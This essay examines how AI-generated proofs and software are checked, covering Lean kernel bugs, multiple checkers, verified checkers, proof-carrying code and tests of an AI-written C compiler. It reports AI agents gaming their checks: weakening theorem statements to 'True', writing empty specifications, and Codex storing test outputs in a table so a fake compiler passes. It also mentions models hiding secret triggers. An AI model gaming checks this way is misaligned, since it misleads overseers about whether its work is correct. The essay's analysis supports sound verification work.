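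Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda flaw, and it was fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that the two reports came close together because models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available.

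An honest author would have been very unlikely to run into the kernel bug. Lean's front end, which turns what people type into proofs for the kernel, catches the malformed definition. To reach the flaw, someone had to write a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel. If honest authors would trigger such a flaw once in a billion theorems, checking the nearly 300,000 theorems in Mathlib would have about a 0.03% chance of exposing it. A producer that searches for flaws can keep using this one after finding it.

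The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* makes the same distinction. It calls a proof attempt honest if the goal is a valid proof, even with bugs in the code, and malicious if the code is designed to mislead the user or exploit flaws. It puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. But comparator, the tool meant for such proofs, also depended on the official kernel, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the bug could get past comparator.

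### What has to work

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a check's result to be reliable. For a Lean proof, this includes the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel, supporting code for tasks such as arithmetic on very large numbers, and the computer itself. If the recipient compiles a stranger's proof, the trusted base also includes the sandbox.

The front end is outside the trusted base by design. After the Collatz incident, some people proposed restricting the programs that can bypass it. De Moura called this misguided because an attacker can also write compiled files directly or tamper with the computer's memory. The kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself.

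Users can also enlarge the trusted base without noticing. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrates this with a few lines of Lean that appear to prove the theorem. One of Lean's text-handling functions has a logical definition, which proofs use, and a faster compiled version. For one extreme input, the logical definition returned an empty string and the compiled version returned the whole text. An optional Lean command accepts the result of compiled code as a proof step, so the company could use this mismatch to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one.

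The kernel worked correctly. The command adds an axiom to the effect that the compiler is right, and that axiom appears in the list Lean prints for the theorem. A recipient who reads the list, or who uses comparator with only the three standard axioms allowed, would reject the proof, but someone who looks only at the blue check marks in Lean's editor would accept it. Lean's developers merged a fix for the associated memory problem about three hours after the report, but the two versions of the function did not agree until five days after it.

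### Other flaws found with AI in 2026

Trail of Bits found the mismatch while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. People using AI found several flaws in the kernel itself that summer, according to The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.33.0* (2026).

| Flaw | Found by | Could it get past comparator with only the official kernel? |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel bug fixed on 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | No |
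| Collatz bug, fixed on 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Yes |
| Six kernel mistakes fixed by 10 August | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with an AI specialised in cybersecurity | One of the six |
| Compiled text function | Trail of Bits, with GPT-5.6 | No, if only the standard axioms are allowed |

Two of the six issues Selsam reported were not known to allow false proofs. Most of the others mattered only if hostile code ran in the same process as the kernel, which Comparator prevents. Such code already had simpler ways to get a false proof accepted.

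*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel, its other checkers and rival proof assistants, after many years in which people had found very few that mattered. The bugs had presumably been there for some time, but AI made it much easier for both defenders and attackers to look for them.

### How much does a second checker help?

Suppose a false proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of slipping through an exploitable flaw in any one checker. The chance that it gets past two is

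P(both) = P(first) × P(second, given that it passed the first).

If the flaws are independent and nobody designed the proof to fit them, the last factor is also 1 in 1,000, and the answer is 1 in a million.

Shared code makes a false proof that passes one checker more likely to pass the other. Mario Carneiro's checker lean4lean also had the Collatz bug, because its code for handling data types was ported from the official kernel. Any false proof that exploited the bug would pass both, so running lean4lean after the official kernel added no protection against it. Even if only a tenth of the false proofs that pass one checker also pass the other, the chance of a false proof passing both is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times what it would be if the checkers were independent.

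A producer that searches for a pair of flaws, one in each checker, makes the factor larger even when the checkers share no code, because it can tailor one proof to two unrelated flaws. The risk then depends on whether the version of the second checker that the recipient runs has any usable flaw. After the summer of 2026, 1 in 1,000 looks like far too low an estimate of that probability. If a determined search succeeds against any given checker half the time, two independent checkers let through a quarter of the attempts. It takes nine checkers to get below 1 in 501, the break-even point when a failure does 500 times as much harm as a success does good.

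The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test suite, provides some evidence of how independent the checkers are. In the round under way in late November, it listed results for 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs. Twenty-seven accepted none of them. The other nine made 29 wrong acceptances in total, or about one for every three proofs, yet six of the nine accepted the same invalid proof. Some of this overlap comes from related checkers, since the six include two pairs with nearly the same name. An AI agent wrote another of the six from start to finish. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction", although it accepts two of the invalid proofs.

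Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worth having. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted. He compares storing complete proofs for rechecking to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't start when the first one breaks down. He prefers an older design in which software can create a theorem only by calling the kernel's inference rules, so it doesn't need to store the proof. He also argues that systems that store proofs tend to put more into the kernel, and that this led to the Collatz bug.

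Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the mistakes Selsam found. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes another bug, still present in the Lean release of 10 August, that let the official kernel accept a proof of `False`. Checkers that derived the relevant rules independently rejected the same file. People built these examples to expose bugs, so Paulson may still be right that no second checker has stopped a false proof in actual use, but the examples show that one can. Stored proofs also help when the producer is untrusted, because without them anyone rechecking the Riemann proof would have had to run Claude's code.

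De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, because the false disproof needed a different bug in each of two programs, but that users must keep both programs up to date.

### Was the logic at fault?

De Moura described the Collatz bug as "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". The difference matters because running more checkers does not protect against a flaw in the logic.

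Good evidence supports his view. Benjamin Werner and Carneiro had shown that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory plus an axiom about very large infinite sets is consistent. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove that Lean's logic and this extended set theory prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The Collatz conjecture is such a statement, so a genuine disproof in Lean would mean that the extended set theory refutes it too. Kumar's proof relied on a step that Lean's logic forbids.

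These results concern the logic as mathematicians write it down. In the essay on soundness bugs, Thomas, the more optimistic author, complains that in practice Lean's logic has been "whatever the kernel accepts". Someone also has to prove that a running checker follows the written rules.

### Checkers with their own proofs

Carneiro had been working on a consistency proof for lean4lean for years. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that this work had exposed one bug that could let false proofs through. In July 2026 the proof did not yet cover the data types involved in the Collatz bug. De Moura expects finishing that part would have revealed the bug.

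Breitner didn't want to wait, so on 30 July he asked Claude to modify nanoda to justify every step in set theory as it went along. This was too slow, but the work led to con-leche, which Claude wrote in Lean and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof interprets each Lean type as a set and each proof of a statement as a member of that statement's set. `False` corresponds to the empty set, which has no members. Con-leche accepts only collections of definitions and theorems that can be interpreted in this way, so it cannot accept a proof of `False` unless set theory is inconsistent.

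This rules out the kind of mistake behind the Collatz incident, even if nobody is looking for it. It doesn't slow checking either. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche needs about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel to check Mathlib.

The guarantee has two weak points. First, the official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, so a bug in the kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. Second, Claude wrote both that proof and the Riemann proof that con-leche later helped to check. An accidental error of this sort is very unlikely, but against a hostile producer the guarantee partly depends on the kernel it was supposed to replace. Other checkers can recheck the correctness proof, which reduces this dependence.

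The proof is also limited to con-leche's source code and doesn't cover the machine code that runs. If a function that con-leche uses had a mismatch like the one Trail of Bits found, the guarantee could fail. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the language Rust, and a verification tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. He kept the algorithm the same because it is the part with a proof. The two programs have different compilers and supporting code, and de Moura considers it very unlikely that both contain the same bug.

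Lean has included both, along with nanoda and lean4lean, since version 4.35.0. One command runs them all alongside the official kernel and a variant that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. De Moura warns that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to the largest projects, one of which already has more than 50 million lines.

### Would an AI do this unasked?

Breitner has not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to, only publicity stunts that made it look that way. Max thinks it will happen, because companies increasingly train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, and models trained on rewards regularly learn to cheat. He says it is unclear whether OpenAI found all its Lean bugs by looking for them or came across some when a model cheated in training.

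Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether, within a year of their essay, someone will publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator. Max wins if this happens and the flaw is found only after at least two experienced Lean programmers have examined the proof and at least 48 hours have passed. Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts would notice quickly because exploits are brittle. For example, writing out the malformed Collatz definition as ordinary source code produces an error before it reaches the kernel, and a program could run that test on every definition in a suspicious proof. He worries about a small exploit hidden in a very large proof, since AI models can now easily write 100 million lines.

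## A decompression program proved correct, and the faults found around it

Lean's kernel can also check theorems about software written in Lean. One example is lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura describes how Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude produce it with little human guidance. Claude wrote a readable implementation, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then stated and proved theorems about it.

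The main theorem is that, at every compression level and for any data smaller than one gibibyte,

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

Testing could never establish this, because there are too many possible inputs. The size limit is a by-product of how Claude built the proof, and de Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed it.

But some useless programs would also satisfy the theorem, such as one that left data unchanged when compressing and decompressing, or one that used a format no other software could read. Lean-zip passes zlib's tests, so it is very unlikely to be either. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, whereas a decompression program mostly receives files from elsewhere, some of them made by attackers. To cover those files, someone would have to define the zlib format formally and prove that the program returns the right data for every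 valid file and an error for every other file.

### Fuzzing lean-zip

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan tried to break lean-zip by fuzzing it, that is, running it on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watching for crashes. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, he removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to a Claude agent, so that the agent wouldn't give up if it learned the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 attack files modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory errors in the Lean code, but it did find two faults, both outside what the proofs covered.

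One fault was in the part of lean-zip that unpacks ZIP archives, which no theorems covered. An archive lists the size of each entry, and lean-zip requested that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the file. A 156-byte archive whose contents were listed as several exabytes therefore made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the figure and handles such an archive without crashing.

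The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. Sums on a 64-bit machine wrap around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. It then reads the file into that space with a limit of n bytes, and anything beyond the 23rd overwrites other memory. Every version of Lean 4 until then had this fault, and a fix was still pending when Gopinathan wrote. His attack file triggered it through the same unchecked size figure, so a single comparison in the archive code would have blocked both attacks on lean-zip. Other Lean programs would still have been exposed.

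The clean result for the Lean code is weaker evidence for the theorems than it seems. Gopinathan's tools looked for crashes and memory errors, and Lean's design prevents most memory errors even without proofs. The tools do not detect wrong output, which is what the main theorem rules out. Claude, which did not know about the proofs, attributed the clean result to Lean's type system. Gopinathan also cites an older and closer parallel, CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. In 2011, researchers tested it with randomly generated programs and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

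### Proof-carrying code

The idea that untrusted software should arrive with a proof dates from the 1990s. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, described a way for a computer to run machine code from a stranger without trusting either the stranger or the tools that produced the code. It has four steps:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. This lists the operations the code may perform and under what conditions, what the code can assume when it starts, and what must hold when it returns.
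2. The producer writes the code and applies a fixed procedure that turns the code and the policy into a logical formula, called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy. The producer finds a proof of the formula, by whatever means, and sends it with the code.
3. The recipient applies the same procedure to the code that arrived and checks that the proof establishes the resulting formula.
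4. The recipient runs the code as often as needed, with no further safety checks.

Recomputing the formula in step 3 protects the recipient. If someone tampers with the code on the way, the formula usually changes and the old proof no longer fits. If the proof still fits, the altered code also obeys the policy. The recipient therefore needs no digital signature, and the producer does the slow work of finding a proof only once. Necula tried this on packet filters, small programs that run inside an operating system and select network traffic. The filters, written in hand-tuned assembly language, ran ten times as fast as equivalent filters in the interpreted language BPF.

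For a small example, suppose the recipient passes the code an array `a` with n entries and lets it read `a[k]` only when 0 ≤ k < n. The producer sends this program, which adds up the entries:

```
i = 0
total = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + a[i]
    i = i + 1
return total
```

The producer also supplies a loop invariant, a fact that holds every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here 0 ≤ i is enough. The verification condition then has three parts:

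- The invariant holds at the start: 0 ≤ 0.
- Every read is allowed: if 0 ≤ i and i < n, then 0 ≤ i < n.
- Each pass preserves the invariant: if 0 ≤ i and i < n, then 0 ≤ i + 1.

All three are true and easy to prove. If the producer had written `i <= n` by mistake, the second part would require that i < n whenever i ≤ n. That is false when i = n, so no proof would exist and the recipient would reject the program.

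But the policy also accepts a program that immediately returns 0, or one that starts at i = 1 and skips the first entry. It also accepts the program with the line `i = i + 1` deleted, which reads `a[0]` forever and so never reads outside the array. Necula's safety theorem has the same limit. It guarantees that the code reads only valid memory, but the conditions on the code's result apply only if the code finishes.

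The recipient can also rule out wrong totals by having the policy require the result to equal the sum of all n entries. The producer then needs a stronger invariant, namely that i never exceeds n and that `total` is the sum of the first i entries. If the recipient wants to rule out endless loops too, the producer must also show that n − i shrinks on every pass and cannot fall below zero. Even this proof is about ordinary whole numbers, while on a real machine a large total can wrap around, as the sum in Lean's runtime did. Necula's worked example also leaves out overflow. Someone has to think of each of these requirements before a proof can cover it.

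### Extending the idea to AI

Writing a policy once and reusing it can reduce the work. *Vision Paper* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) applies this approach to code completion, in which an AI model fills in part of a program. The user picks safety properties, such as "no file path contains `..`", from a list, and the system attaches them as conditions to every function that touches files. The model must write its code in Dafny, a language whose built-in verifier must confirm that each call meets the conditions.

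In their test, GPT-4 had to add a file name to the path of a fixed folder. Its Python version would have let an attacker reach files outside the folder with a name like `../../etc/passwd`. Its first attempt in Dafny provably prevented this. The evidence is a single small task with an old model, and the researchers translated the safety properties into formal conditions by hand. The guarantee also assumes that the program can reach files only through the listed functions.

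In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) extend the scheme from programs to individual answers and call the result proof-carrying output. An authority such as a tax office publishes a formal rule, and the AI returns its answer with a proof that the answer follows from the inputs under that rule. The recipient checks the proof, records a cryptographic commitment to the question, rule, answer and proof in a ledger that nobody can rewrite, and only then acts on the answer. An auditor can later establish what the recipient knew and when.

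Avni and colleagues built working versions for tax calculation, self-driving cars' compliance with rules, and the transparency of recommendations. Their work does not cover free-form text, the authenticity of the inputs, or whether the rule itself is right. A tax bill computed from a forged receipt or a badly translated tax law would therefore pass.

### When the specification is empty or wrong

Theorems can be mis-stated in mathematics too, but programs rarely have a goal as short as the Riemann hypothesis. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to rebuild an existing system in which an AI writes Dafny programs as a step towards Python ones. Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no condition on their result, so the verifier had confirmed little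 more than that they were well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% referred to a separately defined specification.

The low figure shows that a verifier's acceptance can mean very little. It doesn't mean that the other programs were wrong, and the original system had never required such conditions. Vempaty and colleagues also give an example of a condition that is too weak. The task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is at least 0, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. In their own system, which requires a specification, 11% to 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

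Having the same AI write both the code and the checks does not help much, because one misreading of the request can affect both. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026) illustrates this with an online shop. The request includes free shipping on orders of $50 or more and a rule that adding items must never lower the amount charged. These rules conflict, because a $49.99 basket costs $54.98 with shipping, while a $50.00 basket costs $50.00. Three Claude models noticed the conflict, and each resolved it differently. They wrote between 134 and 745 tests each, and every program passed the tests written by its own model while breaking one of the rules.

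In FCP (Formal Context Protocol), two AI models translate the request into formal rules without seeing each other's work or the program. Automated solvers look for contradictions and for cases where the two translations disagree. A person then decides those cases, each presented as a concrete example, such as what a $50.00 basket should cost. A machine can settle whether the program meets the formal rules but not whether the rules capture what the request meant, and Shashank treats these as separate questions.

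Shashank tested the method on tasks with planted contradictions and ambiguities. On four hardware designs, a prover using AI-written conditions certified 56 of the 244 requirements that the designs violated, and FCP certified none. On ten programming tasks, trusting each model's own tests would have let through all 33 violations. FCP let through three, all in a gift-card task where both translators and all three programmers had misread one phrase in the same way. Another translator, told to use the interpretation the others had missed, removed those errors, but Shashank added it after seeing the failure.

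The set of tasks was small, and every model was a Claude model, which makes shared misreadings more likely. The method also needs a lot of human attention. On the reference hardware designs, it accepted at most 31 of 104 formalised requirements without human input.

### How well AI writes verified programs

When someone else supplies the specification, AI is already good at proofs about small programs. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) verified 725 of the 782 programs in DafnyBench, a standard test set. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) used the newer Claude Fable 5 to prove or refute all 189 statements in another set, VERINA. It then introduced a harder set built from Rust programs, where proofs must deal with machine arithmetic, loops and possible failures. With 30 minutes per statement, the system proved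 1,054 of 2,000. The others may not all be failures, because the method of building the set deliberately produces some false statements.

Larger programs are harder because their parts depend on each other. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on writing both the code and the proofs for 43 software projects, against specifications that people had reviewed. The best agent, GPT-5.5 on its highest reasoning setting, proved 87% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. In a few cases, agents replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler and slower one. The specifications allowed this because they didn't mention speed, but it would have disappointed a user who needed fast code.

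These projects started with a specification, which most programming tasks lack. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how much having one matters. They took 500 real bug reports and feature requests from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and built a formal specification for each from the known correct solution. They then tested Claude Opus 4.8 with different amounts of help across three verification tools.

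| What the model had besides the request | Solutions that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with a specification it had to write itself | 83.8–85.6% |
| The location of the code to change | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

A correct specification helped a great deal, and only part of the gain came from revealing where to look. A specification that the model wrote itself did not help. AI auditors passed only 56% of those specifications. The others usually failed because they covered only some of the functions that mattered, so a program could satisfy every stated condition without fixing the bug.

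The tests alone also overstated how many solutions were correct. When auditors searched for inputs on which the unaided solutions behaved differently from the correct ones, the share accepted fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. Some of those differences may be harmless in practice.

The specification is much less of a problem when a trusted older version exists. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents translate CompCert from the proof assistant Rocq into Lean. One expert directed the work, which took about six weeks and ended with proofs of all 4,908 recorded obligations. Early on, an audit by AI agents found that the translating agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to `True`, which is trivial to prove. The code had compiled without errors, but the auditors could spot the problem because they had the original statements to compare with.

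Once the theorem statements were right, people could let an AI change the code and proofs beneath them. GPT-6 Astra spent 24 hours optimising the Lean compiler while keeping the main correctness theorem intact. On 29 small programs, the optimised compiler's code ran in 11.7% less time than the original CompCert's, though some of that difference may have existed before the optimisation. Wang and colleagues list Lean's runtime among the things a user must trust, so a fault like the one Gopinathan found could still affect the compiler.

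### Would proofs make untrusted AI safe to use?

Some researchers want to apply this approach to AI in general. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose building powerful AI systems that provably meet human-specified requirements, and argue that nothing else can guarantee control. De Moura argues more narrowly, about software, that a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit to any fixed set of tests, whereas "A proof cannot be gamed" because it covers every input.

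De Moura is right if the recipient fixes the specification in advance and the checker is sound. Bugs can make a checker unsound, but recipients can reduce that risk by running several checkers. Keeping the specification fixed is harder, because an AI under pressure to produce proofs can look for an easier statement to prove. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), which is enthusiastic about AI-written proofs, warns that models sometimes silently weaken the theorem they are supposed to prove. In Vero, the grader rejected 14% of the best agent's unfinished specifications as cheating. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, has to give empty specifications a reward of zero, because they would otherwise score higher than an honest attempt that fails to verify.

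Ganguly and colleagues prevent the prover from weakening the statements it must prove by having a separate agent write each one and freezing it before the prover starts. A mistake in a frozen statement can still be exploited. An honest programmer would probably do the intended work anyway, but a hostile one could satisfy the statement exactly and put the harm in whatever it omits.

Specifications are hard to write, so De Moura suggests using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification and having the AI prove that its fast version gives the same results. This suits compression, sorting and compilers, but not tasks for which nobody can write even a slow version, such as giving good medical advice. De Moura acknowledges that the specification of a medical device or a voting system "encodes values, not just logic", and that making it formal does not settle who should choose those values.

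Some ordinary programming tasks are also hard to state formally. When Ma and colleagues tried their method on 266 larger tasks, 22 failed with every tool because conditions on inputs and outputs could not describe what the change did. Most of these changes only renamed or moved code. The difficulty is greater for actions in the physical world. A proof about a reactor's control software covers the equations that model the reactor, and someone still has to confirm by measurement that the real reactor follows them. For a requirement like "cause no serious harm", nobody has the equations or an agreed definition of harm.

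A recipient can still gain a lot from a proof that covers only the worst failures. Suppose that 1% of programs are faulty. Half of these corrupt memory and lose the recipient 500, and the other half give wrong answers and lose 5. If a sound program is worth 1, using a program without any check has an expected value of 0.99 − 0.005 × 500 − 0.005 × 5, or about −1.5. A memory-safety policy that rejects the programs that corrupt memory raises this to about +0.97, even though nobody has specified what a right answer is. The same short policy works for every program the recipient receives.

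This strategy requires the recipient to know which failures would do the most harm and to state them exactly. That is realistic for a decompression program, whose worst effects mostly pass through memory and files. It is much less realistic for the systems Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind, whose worst effects would come from how people use their answers or from the systems' own actions in the world.

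## A C compiler written by AI and accepted on its tests

Most software comes without a proof that it is correct, so recipients judge it by its tests. In early 2026 a team of AI agents wrote a C compiler with tests as almost the only check on their work. A compiler translates the source code programmers write into the machine code a processor runs. A bug in the compiler can make a correct program give wrong answers without any warning.

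Nicholas Carlini ran the project at Anthropic and describes it in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. He gave 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a shared codebase and let each one run in an endless loop, choosing its own next task. The agents had no internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000.

Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests, because the agents would solve the wrong problem if doing so passed the tests. He collected existing compiler test suites and wrote scripts that built well-known open-source programs. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to block changes that broke existing code.

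A test suite has hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could work on a different failure, but compiling the Linux kernel is one enormous task, and all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug. Carlini therefore brought in GCC, a mature and widely used compiler. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault lay in Claude's share, and the script could narrow it down by compiling some of those files with GCC instead. Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, so the agents also had to look for bad pairs.

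The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three processor families, and could also compile the database PostgreSQL, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most test suites, including GCC's "torture tests". But the programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisation turned off. It also relied on GCC for the first stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because the code for that stage must fit in 32 KB and Claude's version took more than 60 KB. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations but did not fully succeed.

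He does not recommend using the compiler. The one human-written paragraph in the project's description, *Claude's C Compiler*, warns that "None of it has been validated for correctness".

### Comparing it with other compilers

Regehr (2026), whose research group builds tools for testing compilers, investigated how wrong this compiler was. Two of the group's tools, Csmith and YARPGen, generate random C programs. YARPGen also works out what each program should print. Csmith cannot, so its users rely on differential testing, in which they compile the same program with two compilers, run both versions and compare the results. If the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong, provided the C standard gives the program a definite meaning.

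Early tests by others had found that Claude's compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr ran YARPGen, shrank each failing program to a few lines and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix the bug. One bug made some divisions come out wrong because the compiler treated every unsigned 32-bit number as if it fit in the signed range, which ends at 2,147,483,647. After 11 fixes, tests with about 200,000 programs each from YARPGen and Csmith found no more mistranslations.

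The Csmith result is more informative than the YARPGen result, because all the fixes were made in response to YARPGen failures. Regehr had thought it quite possible that the compiler was so specialised to its original tests that nobody could repair it to handle C in general. He still expects more bugs in parts of the language that neither tool covers, and he has not tried to understand the code.

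Established compilers have bugs too. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 of them, found over three years of using Csmith. Every compiler tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) reports that testers found no wrong-code bugs in the verified part of CompCert after about six years of processor time.

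Differential testing misses any mistake that both compilers make, and separately written programs share more mistakes than one might expect. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) discusses an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs. If failures were independent, two given versions would both fail on about one input in two million, but joint failures were much more common than independence predicts. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody. A model trained on the source code of existing compilers could also learn their misreadings of the C standard.

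### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use, and a recipient tests it on n inputs drawn at random from the same source. The chance that it passes every test is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A program that fails more often than 3/n would have had at least a 95% chance of failing at least one of the tests.

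For Regehr's 200,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/200,000, or about one program in 67,000. Someone who compiled 100 programs of the same kind would face at most about a 0.15% chance of any mistranslation. That is just under the 0.2% break-even point for a failure 500 times as bad as a success is good, so a single night of testing can be enough for a decision that requires a fairly low risk of failure.

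Testing cannot support the most demanding reliability claims. Regulators of civil aircraft commonly ask for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this figure isn't excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years still has about a 10% chance of one such failure. But showing that rate by testing, with n now counted in hours, takes three billion hours without a failure. One copy of the program would have to run for about 340,000 years, or 10,000 copies for 34 years.

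Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered whether fixing bugs as they were found could shorten the wait. They took failure data from six programs and assumed that each fix would keep improving reliability at the rate seen so far. Just finding the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why progress slows. Frequent faults get fixed early, and the remaining ones rarely show up. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad the new one might be, so strictly n goes back to zero whenever somebody changes the program. Regehr's clean runs count in full because they came after the last fix, but they would be weak evidence about a later version from agents that often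 break old features.

Other evidence, such as failure-free use and the producer's record, helps less than its quantity suggests. Littlewood and Strigini show that for someone who starts out knowing nothing about a program, t hours without failure justify only an even bet that it will run for another t hours. Similarly, if a method has succeeded in all n previous projects, they put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. This also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are.

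Cheaper computing has since made much longer tests possible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that testing is then limited by how far one can trust the testing equipment and whatever decides if an answer is right. Popular software can also build up hours in use. A million copies running continuously reach three billion hours in about four months. But the users have borne the risk by then, and the hours count as evidence only if somebody would have noticed and reported a failure.

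### Tests that do not match the use

The 3/n bound also requires that the tests resemble the intended use. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that the tests for Claude's compiler had left out invalid programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of the paper's 46 tests of individual language features but only 83.3% of 299 further tests, and invalid programs accounted for nearly all of the difference. For example, Claude's compiler accepts a program that passes three values to a function that takes two, whereas GCC reports an error.

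GCC's torture tests check that valid programs run correctly, so passing them did not show how the compiler handles invalid ones, and more tests of the same sort would not have helped. This gap matters a great deal to a programmer who relies on the compiler to catch mistakes, but little to someone who only wants to build finished software.

An attacker can cause a more serious mismatch. If a program misbehaves only when its input contains one particular 64-bit number, a random test has about one chance in 2⁶⁴ of finding the fault. The bound on the failure rate for random inputs is still correct, but it doesn't protect against someone who knows the number and can send it. AI models can contain secret triggers of the same kind.

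### When the producer has seen the tests

The derivation of 3/n starts from the chance that a program with failure rate p passes all n tests. If the producer keeps revising the program until it passes those tests, that chance is 1 whatever p is, so passing is no evidence about p.

To measure how far this misleads recipients, Zhao and colleagues built 30 programming tasks. These ranged from a reader for the JSON data format, of about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agents received a written specification and visible tests that each covered one feature. Hidden tests combined the same features without adding requirements. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and a hidden test could require all three in one query.

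Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, so it took the hidden tests to separate good programs from bad ones. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had written a separate routine for each feature and the routines did not share information.

The gap between visible and hidden scores also tended to grow with the size of the task. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points for reference solutions under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. The trend is loose, with an R² of 0.21, so length is a poor predictor of the gap for any single program.

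In the worst case that Zhao and colleagues describe, Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up each program and returned the stored answer. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software kept whichever program scored higher on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

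Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but deliberate tricks like this were rare. Hidden tests that combine features are harder, so an honest programmer of limited skill would leave a gap too. The visible score is misleading to the recipient in either case. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and newer models have come out since the study, so current agents may do better on the same tasks, though people also give them larger ones.

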